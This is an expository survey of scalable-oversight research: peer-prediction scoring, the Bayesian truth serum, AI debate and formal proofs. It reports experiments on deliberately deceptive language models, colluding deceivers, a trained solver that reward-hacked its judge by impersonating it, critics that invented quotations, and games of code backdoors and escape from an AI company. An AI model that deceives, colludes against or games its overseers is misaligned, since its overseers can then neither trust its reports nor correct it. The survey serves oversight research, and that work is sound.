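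The overseer can also make careful work worthwhile by multiplying all the scores by a constant. Better information raises the expected score, as Blackwell's theorem implies, so a large enough multiple outweighs the effort of getting it.

The method has two weaknesses. The overseer must know the prior and how often each kind of product pleases buyers, and honesty is only one of several equilibria. If all buyers always report a pleasant experience, none of them can raise their score by reporting anything else. Each scores −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 when everyone is honest. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) mentions the general problem that uninformative equilibria in the original method can score at least as high as honest ones.

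### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) does not require the overseer to know the prior. People give an answer and predict how everyone else will answer. One part of the payment rewards accurate predictions. The other part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's actual frequency to the geometric mean of its predicted frequencies. The surprisingly popular rule makes a similar comparison to choose an answer.

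Suppose a large crowd examines a program that has a bug, and each member has an independent reading that is right 90% of the time. The 90% who answer "bug" expect 82% of the others to agree, while the other 10% expect only 18% to answer "bug". The geometric mean of these predictions is 70%, so "bug" is surprisingly common. With logarithms to base 2, answering "bug" gains 0.35 bits and answering "clean" loses 1.07. A member whose reading indicates a bug is only 90% sure of it, and so expects to gain 0.21 bits by reporting honestly and to lose 0.92 by reporting the opposite.

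*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes tests on people. Participants saw brand names and scientific terms, a third of them invented, and said which ones they recognized. The scoring heavily penalized people who claimed to recognize invented items, and paying participants by their scores made their answers more truthful.

### What a degraded answer loses

Two models are enough for a simpler payment. A predictor who knows how both tend to answer gives a probability for model B's answer, first without seeing model A's answer and then after seeing it. Model A earns the improvement in the predictor's logarithmic score. If A answers $a$ and B answers $b$, the average payment is

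$$\sum_{a,b}P(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{P(b\mid a)}{P(b)}=I(A;B),$$

which is the mutual information between the two answers.

Suppose each model is right about bugs 90% of the time and their errors are independent given the state. They agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Before seeing A's answer, the predictor assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of B's possible answers. Afterwards, it assigns 0.82 to the answer that matches A's. A's score is log₂(0.82/0.5) ≈ 0.71 bits when the models agree and about −1.47 bits when they disagree, for an average of about 0.32 bits.

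Suppose that A flips a quarter of its answers at random, which lowers its accuracy to 70%. The two models then agree 66% of the time, and the average payment falls to about 0.075 bits. Any answer that A produces from its honest answer alone, with or without added noise, is a garbling of the honest answer. By the data-processing inequality, a garbling can't carry more information about B's answer than the honest answer does. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) bases a family of payments on this principle, and *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) studies how to estimate such payments from data.

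This argument assumes that the predictor knows how the models really answer. If A secretly flips its answers, the predictor is overconfident, and A loses 0.03 bits on average. But a predictor who always expects honesty can also score answers too highly. In the example with the buyers, it would give 0.13 bits to people who always report a pleasant experience and only 0.02 to honest people. A predictor who knew that everyone always gives the same report would give them a score of zero.

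### Swapped answers and irrelevant ones

If both models answer "clean" whenever they believe there is a bug, and "bug" whenever they believe there isn't, they still agree 82% of the time and score 0.32 bits on average. Models that agree to swap their answers therefore score the same as models that answer truthfully. If only one model swaps its answers, and the predictor expects it to be honest, that model scores −1.08 bits on average.

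An overseer whose reading is right 70% of the time can easily detect a complete swap. If her errors are independent of the models', an honest model matches her reading on about 33 programs in 50, and one that swaps its answers matches on about 17. But the models might swap their answers only for programs with parallel processes. If she calls all of those clean because she doesn't know about race conditions, she can't detect the swap from her readings.

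Models that start out honest are unlikely to drift into flipping every answer, because their score would fall along the way. If each model independently flips 10% of its answers, the score drops from 0.32 to about 0.12 bits. It reaches 0 when they flip half, then rises again as they approach flipping all of them.

Models can score even higher by coordinating on something irrelevant than by answering honestly. The data-processing argument doesn't rule this out, because it covers only answers that a model derives from its honest answer. Suppose both models can run a long calculation on a program's text, the predictor can't, and the result is 0 or 1 equally often. If both models report the result, they always agree and score 1 bit, three times the score for honest answers.

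The models score zero if the predictor can do the calculation, because B's answer is then already certain. They also score zero if they all tell the overseer what she expects to hear and the predictor knows what that is. This is an advantage over scoring models against her own judgement, which gives the human simulator full marks.

### Source, target and expert

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses this kind of score to evaluate and train language models. The models that answer the question are the *participants*. They take turns as the *source*, whose answer is scored, and the *target*, whose answer has to be predicted. A separate model, the *expert*, makes the predictions and may be much weaker than the participants.

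For each question, the procedure works as follows:

1. All participants write an answer.
2. For each pair of source and target, the expert calculates the probability of the target's exact text, with and without seeing the source's answer. Three earlier questions with answers show it how the participants tend to write.
3. The source's score increases by $\log \Pr(A_t\mid A_s)-\log\Pr(A_t)$, where $A_s$ is the source's answer and $A_t$ the target's.
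4. With several experts, the source's scores from all of them are added up.

The first theorem is that if all participants and experts share the same prior about how everyone's honest answers are related, then honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected payment. The proof is the mutual-information argument. Experts also have a reason to be honest, because they can earn a logarithmic score for their predictions, though the experiments didn't use this payment.

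A shared prior is unrealistic for models trained on different data, so the second theorem draws each party's prior at random from a common population. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating, with probability $1-\delta$, if the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

$$\frac{16(I_0+L_0)}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{I_0+L_0}{\varepsilon}+\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\delta}\right).$$

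Here $I_0$ limits how strongly one participant's answer can predict another's, $L_0$ limits how much priors can differ, and $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible answers.

These numbers are large even for multiple-choice questions. If there are four options and everyone always gives each a probability between 1% and 97%, the formula requires about 7,500 participants and 7,500 experts for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$. That $\varepsilon$ is nearly half the honest payment of 0.22 in the bug example, in the natural units used here. Free-form answers require far more participants and experts. The training experiment had four participants and one expert, so the evidence that the method works at that scale has to come from the experiments.

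Both theorems also assume that the participants are ideal reasoners. Feng, Yu and Chen point out in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* that this is a standard assumption behind truthful equilibria, but that agents who learn by trial and error may not satisfy it.

### Retraining a deceptive model

Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine and law. They turned multiple-choice questions into free-form ones and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. To create a deceptive model, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers.

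They then tried to undo the damage without correct labels. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answered each question, one of them instructed to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, about sixty times smaller. They trained the deceptive model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer with the higher peer-prediction score.

Training on the answers chosen by peer prediction recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than the usual alternative of having a judge model grade each answer directly, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. The comparison matters because three of the four copies were honest, so training on almost any reasonable choice among their answers might have helped. But the honest majority also made peer prediction easier than it would be in a group of mostly deceptive models.

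In a separate test, Qiu and colleagues scored Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, using a 7-billion-parameter expert. The larger models generally scored higher. Across subject areas, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.50. It was about 0.80 for mathematics, but 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge.

The scores were much less useful for judging individual answers. Their correlation with correctness was 0.19 when the expert had half a billion parameters, but −0.04 when it had 3 billion and −0.16 when it had 7 billion. A judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low values to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome, but this doesn't explain why some are negative. An overseer with a capable judge she trusts would do better to use it directly.

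### Why a weaker expert can do better

Most surprisingly, deception was easier to detect when the gap in size between participants and expert was larger. Qiu and colleagues used experts with 135 million to 7 billion parameters and participants with 2, 8 or 27 billion. In each experiment, all the participants were copies of one model, some instructed to answer honestly and others to give convincing falsehoods. The researchers measured how well an answer's score predicted whether it was honest. Judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

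Their explanation is that a capable expert can work out much of the target's answer alone, so it has little use for the source's. A weak expert relies on the source, which increases both the benefit of an honest answer and the harm of a deceptive one. The bug example shows the effect for an ideal expert. If it has its own independent reading, the average payment to an honest 90% accurate source for predicting another such model is:

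| Accuracy of the expert's own reading | Average payment (bits) |
|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 0.32 |
| 70% | 0.26 |
| 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0 |

An expert that already knows the state learns nothing from the source, because the target's remaining errors are random. But even the least informed expert in the table is assumed to reason perfectly about what one answer implies about another. A real model with 135 million parameters might not understand the answers at all, so at some point making the expert weaker must stop helping.

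The pattern also had exceptions. In tests comparing an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model, an expert with 360 million parameters gave the honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter model the higher score on 80% of questions. A 7-billion-parameter expert did equally well with copies of a model less than a quarter of its size. A 3-billion-parameter expert favoured the honest copy of a 7-billion-parameter model only 44% of the time.

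The theory doesn't explain how the scores can separate just two participants. Qiu and colleagues argue that a well-informed source helps the expert predict a poorly informed target, but not the other way round. Yet by Bayes' rule,

$$\log\frac{\Pr(A_t\mid A_s)}{\Pr(A_t)}=\log\frac{\Pr(A_s\mid A_t)}{\Pr(A_s)}.$$

A perfectly consistent expert would therefore give both participants the same score on every question, even if they differed greatly in knowledge or honesty. Any difference in their scores must come from inconsistencies in the expert's probabilities or from the example answers it sees. Such differences may be useful, but the theorems don't guarantee that they favour the honest model. With three or more participants, an ideal expert can rank them. If two models are 90% accurate and a third is 70% accurate, all with independent errors, the first two score about 0.20 bits on average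 and the third about 0.075.

### When most of the group is wrong

The theorems cover a participant that deviates alone, not a group that colludes. Qiu and colleagues varied the number of deceptive participants, using four copies of Llama-3.1-8B. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest participants scored higher when there was one deceiver, but deceivers scored higher when there were two or three. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher when there were two deceivers, and the results were mixed when there were three.

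They also compared each participant's score with what it would have received if it alone had switched between honesty and deception. By this measure, honesty led to higher scores overall with the small expert, even when three of the four participants were deceptive. This supports the claim about incentives, but an overseer who wants to know which answer to believe has only the actual scores. The tests also didn't cover deceivers who agree on a lie. The deceivers had the same instructions but no way to coordinate, and a question usually has many wrong answers. If they had agreed on the same wrong answer, their answers would have predicted one another much better.

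Honest models can cause the same problem if they share mistakes. Suppose one model is always right about bugs, while two others are right 70% of the time and make identical mistakes. The accurate model scores 0.12 bits with each of the others. The other two each score 0.12 bits with the accurate model and 1 bit with each other, for an average of 0.56. The only reliable model therefore ranks last, even though each model still gets its highest score by answering honestly.

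To check that the method doesn't just reward similarity, Qiu and colleagues tested equal numbers of honest and deceptive versions of three models from different companies. Smaller experts again did better. But models from different companies still learn from much of the same text, so the test doesn't rule out shared misconceptions. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) cite Denisov-Blanch and colleagues (2026), who warn that polling models doesn't consistently improve accuracy and can amplify the misconceptions they share.

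Another objection is that the researchers used prompts to make models deceptive, which may produce cruder lies than training would. Qiu and colleagues therefore also tested the question-answering model that Wen and colleagues had made more persuasive through RLHF. Weaker experts were again better at detecting it. That model is more realistic than one instructed to lie, though the later critique of its training applies here too.

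The scores are also only relative. Qiu and colleagues reply that a developer often just needs to know whether a new version is better than the last, and that many comparisons could be combined into a rating like the ones chess players have. Such a rating would still only rank models against one another, so the top model could be unreliable if all the others were even less reliable.

### The truth serum as a training reward

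No independent replication of these experiments seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but in August Mytsyk and colleagues tried a related idea, using the Bayesian truth serum to reduce sycophancy. For each true-or-false question, a model with 3 billion parameters wrote 64 responses after reading the user's opinion. Each response contained an answer and a prediction of how often people would answer "true". Training rewarded each response according to its truth-serum score within the group, without using correct answers.

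Before training, adding the user's opinion to a test question changed the model's answer 23% of the time. After training, it did so 4% of the time, and accuracy with the opinion included rose from 80% to 93%. The improvement disappeared when the researchers did not reward the predictions. The test had only 100 questions, and the researchers trained each version once.

All 64 responses came from one model, so the method could bring out that model's own belief but couldn't correct it. Mytsyk and colleagues also prove that the reward is the same if every response gives the opposite of its belief, and they rely on the model starting out mostly honest. Training can also get stuck if every response gives and predicts the same answer. The group then earns no reward, but the model has nothing to learn from, so it keeps responding that way. This happened in two of their runs.

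### Knowledge that only one model has

Peer prediction gives a model no reason to report something that none of the others know. If only the strongest model can recognize a certain kind of bug, mentioning it doesn't help an expert predict what the others will write. This may be the most serious limitation for an overseer of a system that knows more than anyone else. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large and varied group of models, so that none can be sure it is the only one that knows. In slides for a talk on the work, they call this and their similar answer to collusion "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

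A score that doesn't depend on peers would avoid the problem. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) proposes one that uses repeated runs of a single model. After the model answers a question, the overseer reruns it on the same question until it gives that answer again. The overseer also runs it on new questions until the same answer appears. The model scores higher if the answer returns quickly on the original question and slowly on the new ones. With the right formula for these waiting times, the average score is exactly the mutual information between question and answer.

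Robertson shows that this is at least as large as the information two peers' answers share. In the bug example, a model that errs at random 10% of the time scores 0.53 bits instead of 0.32, and knowledge that no other model has can now raise its score. But the method rewards consistency rather than truth. A model that always gives the same answer to the same question, and answers "bug" to half of the questions, scores a full bit even if every answer is wrong.

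## Debate before a judge who has not read the text

Peer prediction gives a model no reason to mention a fact that none of the others know, but in a debate that fact may win the argument. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems. Two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers to a question, a judge who may know much less than either picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. Each debater then has a reason to expose the other's false claims, but honesty is the best strategy only if telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one.

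The first experiment in "AI safety via debate" used pictures of handwritten digits. Two debating programs saw the whole picture and took turns revealing pixels to a classifier, which acted as the judge. They could choose which pixels to reveal, but they couldn't lie about a pixel. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels and 88.9% from six pixels chosen by the debaters.

### Stories the judge cannot read

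*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which nineteen people, twelve of them from New York University's student debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The debaters read a science-fiction story of about 27,700 characters. The judge saw only a question about it and two answers, one right and one tempting but wrong. On each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. The software highlighted word-for-word quotations, so debaters couldn't make up a passage, though they could still quote one out of context.

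After every round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round.

Michael and colleagues compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The expert defended the right answer half the time. They meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which the overseer can't tell true outputs from false ones.

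Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, although the debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence, but in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked something useful.

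The judges were better at picking the right answer than at assigning probabilities. Their average score in debates was −0.89, while a judge who said 50% and stopped at once would have scored −1. A judge who was right 84% of the time and always reported 84% would have scored −0.63 before the penalty for extra rounds. Much of the difference came from overconfidence, because judges who were nearly certain were wrong too often.

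Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round, often repeated itself, and was bad at defending wrong answers.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results by making the models more persuasive. Their main debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most convincing one. A tool compared each quotation with the story and marked it verified or unverified, and the researchers instructed the judge to trust only verified quotations.

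| Experts and judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | about 50% | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| GPT-4 experts, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | about 50% | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| GPT-4-Turbo experts, language-model judges (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo experts, human judges (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |

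In a tournament among 20 versions of the debaters, the more persuasive ones led judges to the right answer more often, because persuasiveness helped the honest side more than the dishonest side. More persuasive consultants, however, made judges less accurate. All the models had received training that encourages honesty, so Khan and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for deceptive models.

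No judge in the table did better with a debate than with the full text. An ideal reasoner never would, because the debaters produce the transcript from the story, which makes it a garbling of the story. Debate is useful here only because the judge can't read the whole text or doesn't have time to.

### What a biased adviser can prove

Economists have studied for decades how much a listener can learn from advisers with their own interests. The answer depends on whether the advisers can prove what they say.

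*Cheap talk* is talk that nobody can check and that carries no direct penalty for lying. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information it can convey. In a standard example, an adviser knows a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The listener wants her estimate to match the number, while the adviser wants it to be 0.1 higher. If she believed exact reports, the adviser would exaggerate. At best, the adviser can credibly tell her whether the number is below or above 0.3, so she estimates 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser who sees exactly 0.3 has no reason to lie, because the estimate he wants, 0.4, is equally far from both. If the adviser wants the estimate to be too high by 0.25 or more, cheap talk conveys nothing.

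An extreme case is a debater who wants to win with the same answer whatever the story says. Adding an opponent doesn't help the judge if neither debater can prove anything. Each could make the same arguments whichever answer was right, so if both were skilled, the right answer would win no more often than the wrong one.

This changes when the model can prove its claims. Suppose a program has taken four tests, and every number of passes from 0 to 4 is equally likely. The model can show the overseer the official record, which it can't alter, or stay silent. Its goal is to make her estimate of the number of passes as high as possible.

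If the model always stayed silent, the overseer would estimate 2 passes, so a model with 3 or 4 would do better to show its record. Silence would then mean 0, 1 or 2 passes, and she would estimate 1, so a model with 2 would show its record too. That would lower her estimate after silence to 0.5, and a model with 1 pass would also show its record. Silence can then only mean 0, so the overseer always learns the exact number. Milgrom described this unravelling in *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

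The argument works only if the overseer is suspicious of silence and knows that the record exists. If there is no record half the time, a model may be silent because it has nothing to show. A model with 0 or 1 passes can then stay silent and be mistaken for one without a record, and the overseer estimates about 1.57 passes when she hears nothing. If she naively always takes silence to mean the average of 2 passes, a model with 0 or 1 passes can hide its record even when a record always exists.

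Competition can fix both problems. Suppose a second model has access to the same record and has the goal of making her estimate as low as possible. It will reveal any result below 2, and the first model will reveal any result above 2. If neither reveals a result, the record shows 2 or doesn't exist, and 2 is the right estimate. Even the naive overseer is no longer fooled. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) shows more generally that an unsophisticated judge can reach the right conclusion if, whenever she is about to reach a wrong one, some adviser has the evidence and a reason to correct her.

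The story debates fit this analysis. Judges became less accurate when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the arguments. More surprisingly, language-model judges were most accurate with quotations alone. An ideal judge could have ignored the arguments, so these judges must have given them too much weight, unless the arguments crowded out useful quotations.

### When competition can reduce information

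Competing advisers can reveal less than cooperating ones. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) studies advisers who each choose in advance what signal about the state of the world the judge will see. It calls the situation *Blackwell-connected* if each adviser, acting alone, can give the judge any feasible signal that is more informative than what the others provide. Under this condition, competition can't leave the judge with a strictly less informative signal than the advisers would have chosen together. Without it, competition leaves her less informed for some adviser preferences.

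To see why the condition is enough, suppose the advisers' joint choice ranked strictly above the competitive outcome. Any one of them could have produced the joint choice alone, but none did, so each must like the competitive outcome at least as well. The joint choice was therefore at best equally good for the group.

The condition fails when each adviser holds half of the evidence. In the earlier example where the state is whether two coin tosses differ, suppose each adviser can reveal only one toss. Both want the judge to know the answer, and together they could tell her. But one toss alone is useless to her, so neither adviser has a reason to speak if the other stays silent. In the story debates, both sides could quote any passage, which comes close to meeting the condition. However, a debater limited to 250 characters of quotation per turn may not be able to show ten scattered passages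 that settle the question only when read together.

### When the judge sees the same evidence

Future systems may differ from their overseers in skill as well as in what they have read. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested debate on nine tasks, only three of which withheld an article from the judge. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones.

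On the three tasks with a hidden article, every judge but the weakest was more accurate with debate than with consultancy or unaided guessing. Letting the judge read the article worked better still. On the other tasks, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, debate again beat consultancy, but it had a small advantage or none over letting a weaker judge answer alone. When the judge was as strong as the debaters, debate made it less accurate on the text-only tasks in this second group.

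Consultancy may be too easy to beat, because its expert has to defend a wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the expert argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges found the expert about as convincing when that answer was wrong as when it was right, so training on their verdicts could reinforce the model's mistakes. When an opponent argued against the expert, judges caught many more wrong answers but also doubted some right ones.

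Debate has since produced clearer gains with stronger models on tasks where nothing is hidden. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested it on programming problems and visual puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. Debate improved this score by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy for three of five pairs of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no measurable difference for the other two pairs.

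Debate succeeded in three of the five pairs. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Neither condition held in the other two pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Rounds after the first critique added almost no benefit. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both conditions before relying on debate, but they call this rule a hypothesis because they studied only five pairs.

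*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that most positive findings on debate come from experiments that create the knowledge gap artificially, by withholding reference material from the judge. It proposes a different format that borrows from mediation. Two experts look for agreement or narrow their dispute to the point that decides it, so the judge doesn't always have to pick a side. On three sets of expert-level questions, this format worked significantly better than standard debate.

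People may also start with false beliefs, which judges of unfamiliar stories rarely have. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about ten little-known scientific and technical topics. About half began with a false belief, for instance that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Questioning a single consultant left accuracy roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

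With two possible answers, 57.6% is not far above chance, and part of the rise could come from debate making people doubt beliefs that were usually wrong. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting them discuss the debate with one another did not help. Language models benefited less reliably. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

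### Training the debaters

None of the models in these experiments had been trained on the judge's verdicts, although training is the main purpose of debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a judge's verdicts to train a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, decided whether each final answer was right. In the baseline, the solver was rewarded for convincing the judge. In debate, a second copy of the solver criticized the solution before the judge voted, and its reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that the solver did not win.

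The baseline solver soon learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher and then stayed there. This matters to an overseer who has no correct answers to check against and so can't tell when to stop training.

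| | Peak accuracy | Share of gap recovered, measured from the judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge solving the problems itself | 66.7% | 0 |
| Training without a critic | 72.6% | 0.56 |
| Training with debate | 74.7% | 0.76 |
| Training on correct answers | 77.3% | 1 |

The last column uses the same definition of PGR as the experiments with weak teachers. Kenton and colleagues report 45% because they measure the gain from the peak without a critic.

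But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though they left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably teaches players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. Even a critic told to confirm correct solutions learned to attack them, because only attacks earned a reward.

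With a weaker judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Giving the solver a chance to reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable. A quotation checker like the one in the story debates would have caught the invented quotations directly, but the mathematics debates didn't have one.

### Questions too large to work out

The original theoretical argument for debate is about a gap in computation rather than data.

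A board game with ten possible moves at every turn and 40 turns in all can go $10^{40}$ ways, too many for a judge to check whether the first player can force a win. Instead, debater A claims that the first player can, debater B denies it, and they play a single game with A moving first. If A is right, A can win whatever B plays, and otherwise B can stop the win, so the judge only has to follow 40 moves and see who won.

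Irving and colleagues turned this into a result about classes of problems. A judge with no help can settle the problems in *P*, which a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. If one adviser gives her a solution to check, she can confirm a "yes" answer to the problems in *NP*, which may be much harder to solve than to check. A debate with optimal play lets her settle every problem in *PSPACE*, the class that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes.

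Optimal play may require more computation than any real system has. With *doubly-efficient debate*, developed in later work, an honest debater needs only a reasonable amount of computation, and a dishonest one gains nothing from having much more. A false argument with an error that neither debater can find remains a harder problem.

Suppose debater A claims that a number is prime when it is actually the product of two 300-digit primes. A divides the possible smaller factors into a million ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these million claims is false. B can show that the number isn't prime with a fast test, but to point out the false claim, B would have to know which range contains the factor. Someone who could pick the right range about fifty times in a row, dividing it into a million smaller ranges each time, would have found the factor itself,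 and factoring such a number is far beyond any known practical method.

If B has to challenge one of the claims, it can only guess, and the judge will almost certainly find the challenged claim true. A then wins with a false conclusion. Barnes described this *obfuscated-arguments problem* in 2020. A judge could refuse to trust any long argument whose parts can't all be checked, but then honest debaters who need long arguments would also lose.

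Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what B has to do:

1. A, the *prover*, divides the claim into parts.
2. B, the *estimator*, gives a probability that each part is true.
3. A picks a part and says whether B's probability is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that part, with rewards in every round.

B can now give each range a one-in-a-million chance of containing a factor, which amounts to expecting one false claim somewhere without having to find it. These probabilities are almost exactly right for the true claims, and A can't identify the false claim any better than B can. B's probabilities don't have to be correct, as long as A can't tell them from correct ones with the computation it has. The proof relies on this idea, which cryptographers call *computational indistinguishability*.

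The guarantee applies only if the honest side has a *stable* argument, meaning one whose conclusion hardly changes when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. The argument about the million ranges is not stable. If each claim has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being false, the chance that all of them are true is only 37%. Even if the number were prime, A would need a different argument to show it. We do not know how many important questions have stable arguments.

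*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out two other weaknesses. The 2025 guarantee holds on average instead of in the worst case, and it relies on a weaker notion of equilibrium than earlier work on debate did. The 2026 paper gives a simpler protocol that removes both weaknesses by making honesty the best strategy whatever the opponent does, though it still requires stability.

### Proofs that a machine can check

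An overseer who receives a formal proof doesn't need an honest adviser or an opponent. In 2026, AI systems proved long-standing mathematical conjectures and wrote many of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. As with the hint about a prime factor, an ideal reasoner would learn nothing from such a proof. But a real overseer who could never have found the proof can run the checker and be as sure of the theorem as the system that proved it, even if she doesn't understand the proof and the system is untrustworthy.

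She still has to check that the formal statement means what she thinks it means. A valid proof that a program sorts every list correctly doesn't show whether the program also deletes files. Many things she wants to know, such as whether a summary is misleading, have no formal statement to prove.

Less conclusive checks can still help the judge if she knows how often they fail. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a protocol in which a person accepts a model's claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. The model's eloquence then does not directly influence the decision. If each check lets a false claim through at most half the time, and the checks' errors are independent, a false claim will pass all ten of ten checks less than once in a thousand attempts.

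### How oversight changes as the gap grows

Debate might work with today's gaps between models and fail with larger ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this with four games between a *Guard*, who oversees, and a *Houdini*, who tries to escape oversight. One was debate, with the judge as the Guard. The others were the party game Mafia, a search for hidden backdoors in code, and a role-played escape from an AI company.

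They rated players on the *Elo* scale used in chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is $E_G$ and the Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard wins with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues then compared each model's rating in a game with its general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbot responses. In debates about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the backdoor game, extra ability helped the attacker more than the defender.

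From these trends they estimated the success of *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, and with the best number of steps, the estimates were:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoors in code | 10.0% |
| Escape from the company | 9.4% |

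Debate's lead is misleading because a judge who picks one of two answers at random succeeds half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games. Debate's 51.7% is barely better than guessing.

The estimates also assume that skill in each game keeps rising in a straight line with general ability, and that votes on chatbot responses measure that ability well. The models played deceptive roles because prompts told them to, and deception learned in training might look different. The debate game counts both debaters as the judge's opponents, even though one of them defends the right answer. The percentages are therefore better read as an illustration of the method than as a forecast.

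The calculation multiplies the success rates of the steps, which assumes that they fail independently. If two steps each succeed 72% of the time, the overall chance of success is 52% under this assumption, but 72% if the steps always fail together. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another in ways that make errors add up or cancel out.

### Evidence that shares its mistakes

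The same difficulty arises whenever a judge has to combine many pieces of evidence. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that existing oversight methods have no good way to deal with it. Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, is a co-author. The paper discusses a future in which AI agents do most of the research on whether the next system is safe to use, and someone has to combine the results into an overall probability.

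Suppose ten studies each produce a result that is three times as likely if the system is safe as if it isn't. If the studies are independent and the overseer starts at 50%, the odds of safety become $3^{10}$, or about 59,000 to 1. If all ten depend on one assumption and would all be wrong if it failed, they may provide no more evidence than one study, which would leave the odds at 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. An overseer who treats such studies as independent can therefore be far too confident, even if each study is sound.

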